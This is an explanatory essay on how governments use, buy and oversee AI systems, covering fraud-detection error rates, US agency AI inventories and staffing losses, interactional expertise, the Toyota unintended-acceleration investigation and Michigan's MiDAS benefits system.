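# Public-sector expertise in AI: how governments use, supply and oversee systems that private firms know better

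## What governments do with AI and where their knowledge falls short

Public-sector expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) is the knowledge that government bodies have, or can get from others, when they use, buy, fund, build or oversee AI systems. It matters because private firms employ most of the people who know how the leading systems work, while public bodies are accountable for how those systems affect taxpayers, patients, claimants and soldiers. Governments also have several roles in the AI market. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists them as regulators, users, integrators, investors and market shapers.

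Four roles are enough for the narrower question of what officials have to know. A government is a user when its staff work with an AI system, and a buyer when it chooses and pays for one. It is a source when AI work depends on its money, its data or systems it has built. It is an overseer when it checks AI, whether its own or anyone else's, and decides whether the use may continue. A large agency usually holds all four roles, often in separate offices.

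### One agency in four roles

A hypothetical benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 households and buys a fraud-detection system from a vendor, a firm that sells AI to public bodies.

Its caseworkers are the users, who see a flag beside some of the claims and have to decide what to do about it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the system flags 90 per cent of those along with 5 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. A caseworker who has heard that the system catches 90 per cent of fraud, and who treats a flag as near-proof, will wrongly suspect most of the households it flags. She can avoid this without knowing how the software works, but she needs the 15 per cent figure and domain knowledge, which here means understanding benefits work well enough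 to judge whether a late form is fraud, a slip or nothing at all.

The officials who buy the system face their questions earlier, during procurement, the formal process of choosing, contracting and paying a supplier. They need to know whose claims the vendor used to measure the 5 per cent error rate, because a rate from a city with steady employment may not hold in a region of seasonal work. They also need to know who will test the system again after an update and who will keep the logs. They need technical expertise, the ability to build, modify or test an AI system, to check the error rate, and a well-drafted contract to obtain the logs.

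The agency also supplies the training data, which the vendor takes from the agency's old case files. Those files record confirmed fraud only where investigators looked for it. If investigators spent ten years checking single parents more than anyone else, the files will contain more proven fraud by single parents, and the system will tend to flag more of them. The vendor's engineers may be unable to see this in the data, but the investigators could quickly explain it if asked. If the agency had built the system with its own staff, it would have needed engineers too.

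Finally, the agency's own governance team or an outside auditor has to oversee the system. The overseer has to examine the system as deployed, including the software and the staff, data and procedures around it. This means finding out how many flagged households lost their payments, how many of those won on appeal, and whether caseworkers ever overrule a flag. The overseer then has to decide whether the system should keep running.

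Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites highly publicised failures in the Netherlands and Australia as a warning to American agencies. People suffered financially and psychologically, and the Dutch affair contributed to the fall of a government. In Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, the central step was simple arithmetic. The government spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year and raised debts where the result disagreed with what the person had reported. An official could follow this without technical expertise, but to see the mistake, they had to know that casual workers earn unevenly and that the benefit rules applied to each fortnight separately.

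At a conference in November 2026, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, spoke about systems that administer benefits for millions of people. She said the people working on them need to combine technical knowledge with an understanding of the programme and of what happens when it fails, MeriTalk reported.

### Expertise, access and authority

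There is an information asymmetry between the agency and its vendor, meaning that one party to a transaction or a rule knows relevant facts that the other does not. Before the contract, the vendor knows how often the system made errors for earlier customers. The agency cannot tell a good product from a bad one, so it may pay a good product's price for a bad one. After the contract, the vendor can change the model or skip a round of testing without the agency noticing. The agency, in turn, learns which flagged households turned out to be honest, which the vendor knows only if the agency shares it.

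An agency that struggles to oversee an AI system may lack expertise, access or authority, and hiring engineers only fixes a lack of expertise. If an inspector has the code and test results but cannot interpret them, she lacks expertise, and ten good engineers would solve her problem. If the vendor keeps the model and logs to itself, the new engineers could not examine them either, because the agency lacks access. Access covers whatever an overseer may see or test, which includes the model, its documents and logs, and the staff who work on it. An inspector who understands the system and has seen everything, but may only write a recommendation, lacks authority, the power to demand a change or stop the use.

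The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hired a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities online. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, IRS officials did not know that ID.me was using AI as part of the service. Procurement staff told the auditors that contracts describe the result an agency wants and may never mention the technology. The officials mainly lacked information rather than expertise. An engineer might have guessed that AI was involved, since the service included biometric identification, but a guess is less reliable than disclosure by the vendor. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since directed agencies to require such disclosure where appropriate.

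For many AI uses, OMB asked agencies in 2024 whether they had access to the code (*Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, 2024). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has no equivalent question. Agencies now report whether a project includes custom-developed code and give a link if the code is open source. Neither answer shows whether the vendor is keeping the code from the agency, which is the most common difficulty.

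The US Department of Defense is the clearer example of missing authority. In 2021 it adopted six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the department's AI projects, said that the document containing the tenets is a memo and "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. More staff might help officials comply but would not oblige them to.

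### Counting the uses

The knowledge gap in agencies that do not specialise in AI depends partly on how much AI they have to understand. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of "use cases", specific situations in which they design, develop, procure or use AI. Brookings counted 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth in reported uses since 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings put it at 69 per cent. Both counted 3,611 uses for 2025, but Government Executive compared them with a 2024 total of 1,757. Several agencies had missed the original 2024 deadline, and that year's list had grown to 2,133 by the time FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, looked at it again. The 69 per cent figure is better because it uses this fuller total.

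Even 69 per cent overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a NASA spokeswoman as saying that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had begun to list research projects. In 2024 OMB exempted almost all research and development from reporting; in 2025 it exempted only basic and applied research, and asked for projects meant to produce an application for the agency. Excluding NASA from both years reduces the growth to about 51 per cent.

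Other rules pushed the numbers down. In 2025 OMB let agencies report twenty common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code, so a tool used throughout a department may count once. The inventory also excludes defence and the intelligence agencies. The 2023 baseline was weak too. GAO reviewed the early inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that fifteen correct theirs. An entry also need not be a working system. FedScoop found that about 9 per cent of the 2025 entries were already retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of those with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier.

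The IRS records give a clearer view because they include start dates. The agency reported 10 uses in August 2022 and had 126 active ones in June 2025, but GAO identified 43 that had begun before August 2022 and entered the inventory only later, so the true starting figure was closer to 50 than 10. Still, 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025, so use did grow, though at roughly a fifth of the rate that the raw count suggests.

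The bigger problem for oversight is that agencies report little about the uses that matter most. OMB requires extra information on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people. Agencies placed 445 uses in that class in 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of those in deployment lacked some of the required information on how the agency limits the risks. Where a field is empty, the agency may still have run the test, but a reader outside it cannot find out. The class may also be too small. Agencies put another 110 uses under "presumed high-impact but determined not", and many did so by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell" when software informs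 a human who then decides. In the benefits agency, a caseworker signs every decision, so somebody could argue that the fraud flag is not high-impact.

### Counting the people

Brookings reviewed more than 56,000 technical job listings that the federal government had posted since 2016 and found that a little over 1,600, just under 3 per cent, named AI skills. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 per cent in 2024, when 318 listings named them. The count probably misses some people who do AI work, since a statistician or data scientist can do it under a job title that doesn't mention AI. Brookings also noted that some recent postings meant to speed up AI adoption mention neither AI nor technology. The 3 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of how often the government asked for AI skills, but only a rough measure of how many experts it employs.

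For a while, the US government sought more AI staff. After an executive order of October 2023, OMB reported over 150 hires into AI posts and expected 94 more by the end of summer 2024 (FedScoop, *Agencies have cleared AI executive order's talent benchmarks, GAO says*, 2024). Many of these hires were still on probation when the next administration began to cut the workforce in early 2025, which made them the easiest staff to dismiss. Nobody has published how many of them left. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, the government posted 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise.

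The IRS has lost AI staff, and the losses affected the agency in each of its four roles. GAO reported that between January and May 2025 the agency's research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about 10 per cent of its staff. They retired, resigned, lost probationary posts or went on long administrative leave. Most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects, though for some AI was only part of the job. The IRS later rehired some of the 63 but moved many of the returning staff to other work.

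As a user, the IRS relies on AI to score tax returns for risk, and an official then decides whether to audit. One official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns because it might have no staff left to audit them. As a buyer, the IRS involved contractors in about 80 per cent of its AI uses, but its procurement office lost over 40 per cent of its people between May and June 2025, including those who best knew the technical details of existing contracts. Its role as a source of data suffers more slowly, as fewer auditors carry out fewer audits and so produce less data on which returns were actually wrong. The IRS needs that data to retrain its models when tax law changes.

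The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors. GAO found that the team suspended its quality reviews of the AI inventory because it lacked people, and accepted incomplete entries. GAO then found at least one fault in 62 entries, and over a quarter of all entries did not state what benefit the agency expected. GAO warned of a higher risk that projects would fail, but its findings do not establish that any taxpayer was treated wrongly. The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed, and a hiring freeze would have kept it from recruiting people with those skills anyway. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one for a workforce plan.

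There is some evidence, though not from AI oversight, that technical staff change results in benefits work. MeriTalk cited a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* of four states that resumed eligibility checks for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Two federal bodies helped these states, one of them the US Digital Service, a unit of technologists. The researchers estimated that the help raised automated renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut denials on procedural grounds by 8.3 points, compared with other states. According to the account given at the conference, the combination of technical and policy expertise made the difference.

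GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions called for AI skills, so it had trouble describing its shortage. The department's Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach the rest of the department about the six tenets, had authority for ten posts and had filled three by February 2026, Military Times reported from a GAO review published that October. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

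The seven vacancies do not show that oversight has failed, because the three people in post may be enough for the most urgent work and other offices may do some of it. The nearest evidence of an effect is self-reported. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the council's long pause that more collaboration could have eased. The survey behind the findings covered only ten officials and ten projects, some at an early stage, out of more than 300. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. They may have lacked expertise, or nobody may yet have made the decision or told them about it. The department agreed to address the division's staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October 2026.

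## Does an overseer have to understand the system?

In May 2023 Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told a Senate committee that "Government cannot govern AI if it doesn't understand AI", MeriTalk reported. He called bringing technical talent into the federal workforce the biggest obstacle to effective regulation. Whether his remark is true depends on what "understand" means, though the lost staff at the IRS and the empty posts at the Department of Defense make it easy to accept. An engineer who can retrain a fraud-detection model understands it. An official who cannot retrain one, but has talked with such engineers for years and notices when one of them avoids a question, also understands something. If officials like her can do much of the oversight, governments need fewer engineers than Ho's remark suggests.

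### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) name these abilities in *Expertise Revisited I*. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, which for AI amounts to technical expertise. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the language of a field to discuss its work with specialists without being able to do it. Talking with practitioners doesn't teach someone to do their work, but Collins and Evans claim that a person who talks with them for long enough can come to judge technical questions as well as the practitioners do.

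The term came from Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical arguments although he was not a physicist. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the level the large detectors needed, so their extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, but he said this noise would be tedious to remove, not a fundamental obstacle.

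Someone who had read a good popular book on the subject could have followed Barish's point but would probably have stopped there. Collins knew what to ask next because he had spent years talking with the physicists. Reading their papers would not have been enough, since a paper does not show whether specialists take it seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming a link between his early gravitational-wave sightings and bursts of gamma rays. His colleagues hardly noticed it, but an outsider reading the paper had no way of knowing that. Similarly, an official who reads AI papers cannot tell from them when specialists have stopped trusting a test result. Collins and Evans also suspect that the fluency decays without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, an official who learned the language of AI several years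 ago and then moved to another office may have lost much of it.

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. A judge questions a practitioner and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart from their answers. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field. The rules helped him, because the organisers banned mathematics, asked nothing personal and edited the answers to hide differences of style. Collins and Evans later ran the game with people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find the point at which talk alone stops being enough, and were surprised not to find it. Most of their results compare groups, so they are weak evidence of how much any one person knows. A person can count as an interactional expert without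 passing the game. Collins and Evans suggest imagining the game and asking which questions one would fail.

Domain knowledge differs from both because it concerns the work in which the system is used. A benefits caseworker is also a contributory expert, but in benefits work. General AI literacy is shallower than interactional expertise and covers what a short course teaches, such as that language models invent facts and that systems trained on old data repeat past habits in new decisions. Collins and Evans do not count classroom learning as interactional expertise, because students learn a subject as teachers present it rather than as specialists argue about it. An official with general AI literacy knows to ask a vendor for the system's error rate, while one with interactional expertise can also tell when the answer is evasive.

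### The argument behind Ho's remark

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Oversight means judging whether a system does what it should.
2. That judgement needs technical expertise.
3. Governments lack technical expertise.
4. So governments cannot oversee AI until they acquire it.

Ho's own proposals were less strict than this. He asked for partnerships with universities, teams that mix skills, and new career paths for technologists. But the strict version is worth testing because people often draw its conclusion.

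The opening definition is nearly right, but it leaves out the authority to act on the judgement, and its word "should" covers questions that aren't technical. The fraud-detection system in the hypothetical benefits agency wrongly flags 11 honest households for every two fraudulent ones it catches. Whether that is tolerable depends on the law and on what voters and their representatives will accept, and an engineer has no special standing to decide it.

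Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, similarly divide a decision into a technical phase, which establishes facts, and a political phase, which settles priorities. People need expertise or relevant experience to take part in the technical phase, but only a stake in the outcome to take part in the political one. Under this scheme, politicians may reject expert advice as long as they do not misstate what the experts agree on or how firmly. Even a purely political overseer therefore has to understand the advice well enough to report it accurately.

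The remaining claim is that the factual half of the judgement needs technical expertise. An agency can often judge results without knowing the mechanism that produced them, just as a patient can tell that a painkiller works without knowing any chemistry. But some failures appear only to people who know how to produce them. An American investigation of runaway cars gives evidence for both views.

### The Toyota investigation

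In 2009 and 2010, a growing number of American drivers complained of unintended acceleration in their Toyotas. A crash near San Diego in August 2009 killed four people. Many critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer replaces the cable that linked the accelerator pedal to the engine in older cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, already had other explanations: floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who mistakenly pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Members of Congress questioned whether the agency had the technical capacity to rule out the electronics.

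An expert committee reviewed the affair in the Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). Its chapter on the evidence, the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, shows how much NHTSA could learn without examining the software. Analysts searched more than 400,000 complaints and found 9,701 that reported unintended acceleration, of which 5,512 gave enough detail to use. In more than two-thirds of those, the car was stationary or moving at under 15 miles an hour, and many drivers said that the brakes had failed at the same moment. The brakes in these cars worked independently of the throttle, and tests on Toyota Camrys showed that the brakes could stop a car accelerating from low speed even with the throttle wide open. It was hard to see how brakes could fail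 completely and then recover without leaving any damage, but a driver pressing the accelerator instead of the brake would explain the acceleration, the apparent brake failure and the lack of damage.

Investigators then examined 58 crashes in which they expected the cars' data recorders to hold readings. They set aside six with missing or faulty readings and twelve that did not look like unintended acceleration. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the pedal. In the other 39, they judged that the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal, and in 29 of these the recorder showed no braking. All this required knowledge of cars, crashes and drivers, but nobody had to read any code.

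In March 2010, at Congress's request, NHTSA brought in NASA engineers with skills in software and electromagnetic interference. They worked for ten months and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in February 2011. They looked for faults that the car's own safeguards would miss, and found two theoretical routes to a wide-open throttle. In one, the main processor's software fails and the supervising processor does not detect the failure. In the other, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors together imitate a pressed pedal's signal. One driver's faulty pedal did contain a "tin whisker", a hair of metal that had formed an unwanted electrical path between the sensors. Complaint statistics would never have revealed that mechanism, so this part of the case supports the view that judgement needs technical expertise.

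The NASA team, however, used ordinary records to check whether double faults were happening on the road. If they were, many more cars should have had only one of the two faults, which the car would usually detect and a garage would repair. Warranty records showed fewer of these repairs than there were complaints of high-powered acceleration, so the team judged a double fault an implausible cause. The team had less evidence about the software. All the program's tasks shared one large block of memory, which prevented automated analysis, so the engineers had to inspect the code by hand. They found no evidence of a fault that would open the throttle, but noted that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software has no faults.

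The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". This claim was firmer than NASA's finding, so it broke the condition that Collins and colleagues set for politicians.

The committee concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its inquiry, and even asked whether the grounds for suspecting the electronics had been strong enough to justify the NASA study. According to Claims Journal's *Electronics in Autos Pose New Safety Issues* (2012), the committee also found it "troubling" that the agency could not convincingly answer the public's concerns. Some software faults leave no physical trace, as the committee acknowledged, so good evidence from crashes may not satisfy someone who suspects such a fault. NASA's involvement did not satisfy everyone either. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy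 critical of the investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions, which, if true, means that those experts lacked access rather than expertise.

NHTSA lacked some of the necessary expertise, but the government had it at NASA. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless cite the Toyota case as a telling example of governments' lack of AI expertise. They argue that experts are scattered across many agencies and that there are too few of them even in total. The case is good evidence that experts are scattered but weaker evidence that there are too few. The coordinating body they propose could help one agency find another's engineers, but it would not help much if nobody in government had the skill.

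NASA had software specialists to lend because it needed them for its own work. Governments may have no such specialists to draw on for the most advanced AI. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel says that the necessary expertise sits almost entirely inside the firms that governments want to regulate. The brief includes little data to support this, and "almost entirely" may be too strong, but the claim is broadly consistent with the hiring figures. Von Knebel adds that regulators who fall behind can no longer ask companies critical questions. They have then lost interactional expertise, which can happen even at an agency that still employs some engineers.

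A government can oversee a system by drawing on outside expertise, but the argument also assumes that it must first acquire its own. The committee expected NHTSA to need more specialised knowledge but thought it unrealistic for the agency to employ people with all of it, Claims Journal reported. It advised NHTSA to stay in close contact with electronics experts and be more active in setting standards, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Report Tells U.S. Auto Safety Agency How to Keep Up*. People acquire interactional expertise through this kind of regular contact. An agency can also leave much of the technical judgement to others. The sociologist John Downer argues that aviation regulators do this by judging the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft. A weaker version of Ho's claim still holds. Somebody in government has to know when a question needs engineers and what to ask them, and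 must have access to engineers who are independent of the firm in question.

### Deferring to technologists

A government that hires many engineers can still err by leaving too much to them. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, a response to the hearing at which Ho and others spoke, Mittelsteadt (2023) warned that officials were handing AI policy to technologists and crowding out other kinds of knowledge. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, accepts that most public bodies have too little technical capacity, so he and Ho disagree mainly about who should lead.

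Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a national AI research resource, a shared supply of computing power and data. Congress required its twelve leaders to be technical experts. But the resource was meant to address a possible economic problem, that the cost of computing keeps people outside the large technology companies from developing AI. The task force's 104-page final report included detailed plans for running the service and, by his count, two paragraphs on that problem. He adds that, according to market research, computing costs seldom keep newcomers out.

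The two paragraphs show that the task force neglected the question, but not that it reached the wrong answer. Mittelsteadt himself says the resource may be a good idea. The planned service was also for researchers and students, and a study of barriers to business would not settle whether universities can afford enough computing power. Mittelsteadt also points to the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, where 22 of 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. An executive may know little about how models work, so that figure partly measures the influence of industry.

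Some survey evidence suggests that the choice of adviser affects the advice. Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026), in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, surveyed more than 190 people and organisations in France, Germany and Switzerland. Those active in many policy fields were more likely to want one set of AI rules for all sectors, while those focused on a single field leaned towards separate rules. The authors call the evidence indicative, and the single-field respondents specialised in areas such as health, not AI engineering.

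Choosing the advisers is also partly a technical judgement, so the problem is circular. Collins and colleagues point out that neither politicians nor experts reliably recognise whose knowledge is relevant. They would have specialists from the field and social scientists who study expertise make the choice together. This proposal somewhat favours their own field, since they study expertise themselves, but they do cite a case in which scientists left out people who knew something important.

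After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, scientists dealing with radioactive contamination on sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England, treated the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation. They did not see that the farmers' knowledge of how sheep farming worked on those pastures was also relevant. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to understand what the farmers could tell them, but the farmers did not need to learn physics.

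### Four people with different kinds of knowledge

A caseworker in a benefits agency who knows benefits law but no machine learning can still judge the claim in front of her, and she may be the first to notice that the system keeps mistaking late forms for fraud. But she sees only the claims that the system flags, so she never sees the fraudulent ones it misses. She is also badly placed to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose she handles 60 flagged claims a year, of which about nine turn out to be fraudulent. If an update reduces the share of correct flags from 15 to 10 per cent, she will find about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To catch these problems, someone has to pool the results of many caseworkers and check a sample of unflagged claims, but she does not need to be an engineer to ask for that.

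An engineer who knows machine learning but not benefits law can rerun the vendor's tests and check whether claims from the training data have slipped into the test data, which would make the system look better than it is. He may still miss a mistake in what the data means. Suppose the old files mark 1,000 cases as fraud, but 300 of them were really the agency's own payment errors. A model that reproduces the files perfectly will score 100 per cent on his test and be wrong about 300 households. He would probably have approved Australia's Robodebt system too, since its arithmetic worked as designed. To avoid such mistakes, he should spend time with caseworkers and learn how they use the word "fraud", but he does not need a law degree.

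A purchasing officer's main task is to question a vendor who knows more than she does, so interactional expertise is the most useful kind for her. She does not have to build the system or decide claims. Lowering a fraud-detection system's threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. She should therefore ask whether the vendor's two figures, 90 per cent of fraud caught and 5 per cent of honest claims flagged, come from the same threshold. If the system flags 10 per cent of honest claims at the threshold that catches 90 per cent of fraud, only about 8 per cent of the flagged claims will be fraudulent, instead of 15. Like Collins's question about power recycling, this one is easy to understand once somebody has asked it.

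But she cannot check the answer herself. A vendor can reply fluently and be wrong, so she also needs an engineer and a contract that lets the engineer test the product. Collins did not think that his question entitled him to overrule Barish, who would be accountable for the detectors. But the purchasing officer is accountable for the purchase herself, so she can refuse to buy if the vendor's reply leaves her in doubt.

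The fourth person tests whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can break into computer systems. Waiting for results from real use would be reckless, because the first clear result might be an attack on a hospital. The tester has to get the model to use whatever ability it has, which takes contributory expertise in both computer security and working with AI models. Suppose the model succeeds at a certain break-in on 5 per cent of its attempts. A tester who tries once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail, but if she tries 50 times, and the attempts are independent, she has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Attackers can also try many times, so repeated attempts give her a better measure of the danger. She needs security skills to see whether a failed attempt came close, and skill with models to know whether better tools or instructions would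 have made it succeed.

An official with only interactional expertise could read the tester's report and ask how many attempts she made, but could not run the missing ones himself. Even a skilled tester's failure to find something does not prove that it is absent, as with Toyota's software. She may also lack domain knowledge, such as how well real hospitals defend their networks, and her results do not settle how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits.

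### How sharp is the line?

The purchasing officer raises a difficulty for Collins and Evans. If her question stops a bad purchase, she seems to have contributed to a technical decision, although she is supposed to have only the language. Critics including the philosophers Plaisance and Kennedy, and Goddiksen, have questioned their definitions. Collins and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of expertise has been "troublesome from the start". Scientists who review papers rely mainly on interactional expertise, yet they plainly contribute to the science. In literary criticism, it is hard to say what the practical work would be apart from the talk. Collins and colleagues reply that such borderline cases irritate philosophers but cause no serious trouble in the real world, where the distinction is still useful.

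That reply is mostly good enough for oversight. The label the officer gets does not affect the purchase, as long as her agency knows which questions she cannot answer.

Plaisance and Kennedy also want a broader definition of interactional expertise. As Collins and Evans quote them, they would count anyone with the linguistic ability to interact "interestingly and productively" with contributory experts, partly to give more communities a voice in technical decisions. Collins and Evans object that people are poor judges of whether they have this ability. Parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism had a large stake and vivid experience, but they did not know the specialists' discussion well enough to tell which papers were credible. Collins and Evans therefore want independent grounds for a claim to interactional expertise, such as the time someone has spent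 among the specialists. An agency could apply the same check to an official or consultant who claims interactional expertise in AI.

Collins and Evans are less persuasive on whether practice improves understanding. They cite work by Ribeiro, who found that people with more practical experience of a field tend to understand it better, but they answer that such people also hear more talk about the field, which may be the real cause. An agency does not have to settle the question, because its purchasing officers will get both the practice and the talk if they sit with engineers who are testing a system and try some of the tests themselves.

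## What agencies learn by using AI

An agency can learn a lot about an AI system without knowing how it works internally, because the system's mistakes show up in the agency's work. For example, caseworkers notice that a system keeps flagging people with seasonal jobs for fraud. Claimants complain, and some appeal and win.

These signals are patchy, though, because people complain only if they know what has happened to them and think a complaint is worth the trouble. A quiet month may mean few errors or just few complaints. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes an internal-control office in Brazil's Federal District whose average processing time fell by 18.2 per cent as staff learned to use generative AI. The only information on errors in the office's own report was that nobody had reported any problems with the AI. Gomes managed the office and signed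 that report, but even an independent author could not have worked out an error rate without staff rechecking some of the work.

### Estimating errors from a sample

Suppose a system flags 10,000 of an agency's 200,000 claims as possible fraud. Staff recheck a random sample of 400 flagged claims against the original documents and find that 300 are legitimate, so about 75 per cent of the flags are wrong. Because a different sample would have given a slightly different figure, the agency calculates the standard error, which is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400, or about 2.2 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval of about 71 to 79 per cent. Of the 10,000 flags, then, about 7,500 put honest households under suspicion and about 2,500 identify fraud.

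Checking flagged claims cannot show what the system missed, so staff also recheck a random 1,000 of the 190,000 unflagged ones. They find five frauds, a rate of 0.5 per cent, which suggests the system missed about 950 in all. With only five cases, that estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 300 to 2,200.

The system catches about 72 per cent of frauds, based on 2,500 caught and an estimated 950 missed. If it missed only 300, the share is 89 per cent, and if it missed 2,200, it is 53 per cent. The agency therefore knows fairly precisely how often it bothers honest people but has only a vague idea of how much fraud it stops. Rechecking 4,000 unflagged claims and finding 20 frauds would narrow the range for the share of fraud caught to about 63 to 81 per cent.

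A vendor's high accuracy figure can mislead. This system sorts 191,550 of the 200,000 claims correctly, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 96 per cent accurate. But a system that never flagged anything would be right about 196,550 of them, or 98 per cent.

If a recheck takes an hour, one caseworker could do all 1,400 in less than a year. The agency needs domain knowledge, its own files and a manager with the authority to take someone off the normal caseload. It doesn't need an engineer or the vendor's permission.

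The estimates hold only if the samples are random. People who appeal are not a random sample of those the system flags, because people with lawyers or strong cases are more likely to appeal. The planners of Australia's Robodebt scheme made a related mistake. According to extracts from the royal commission's report posted by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, they seem to have assumed that the many discrepancies between tax and benefit records in earlier years meant that many debts were waiting to be collected. But a discrepancy is not always an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

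The reviewers should also not know whether the system flagged a claim. Someone who knows that a file was flagged will look harder for fraud, so the agency should mix flagged and unflagged files and hide the flags. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one honest claim in 200 fraudulent, they will report about five frauds in 1,000 unflagged claims even when there are none, which could account for the entire finding above. A second person should check those five claims.

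Even a well-run sample shows how many flags are wrong but not why, although a caseworker who reads all 300 may spot a pattern. It can also miss rare harms. If a fault affects ten of the 10,000 flagged households, a sample of 400 will miss all ten about two times in three. The results describe the system only as it was when staff drew the sample, so they have to draw another after an update, which they may not know about unless the contract obliges the vendor to tell them.

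### Michigan's silent claimants

The failures that made the news in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands were so large that agencies hardly needed a sample to find them. In all three places, somebody in government had evidence of the problem long before the government acted.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes such systems as hand-coded, to distinguish them from machine-learning systems, which learn their rules from data.

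When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, her silence counted as deliberate fraud under the rules. Certain multiple-choice answers also counted as fraud, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from her tax refunds and wages. One woman's benefits had ended ten months before a questionnaire appeared in her online account, and she never answered it. The agency charged her $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

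The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. Only 4,955 other cases from the period had been through an appeal, so an agency that relied on appeals to check MiDAS's accuracy would have learned about roughly one case in fourteen.

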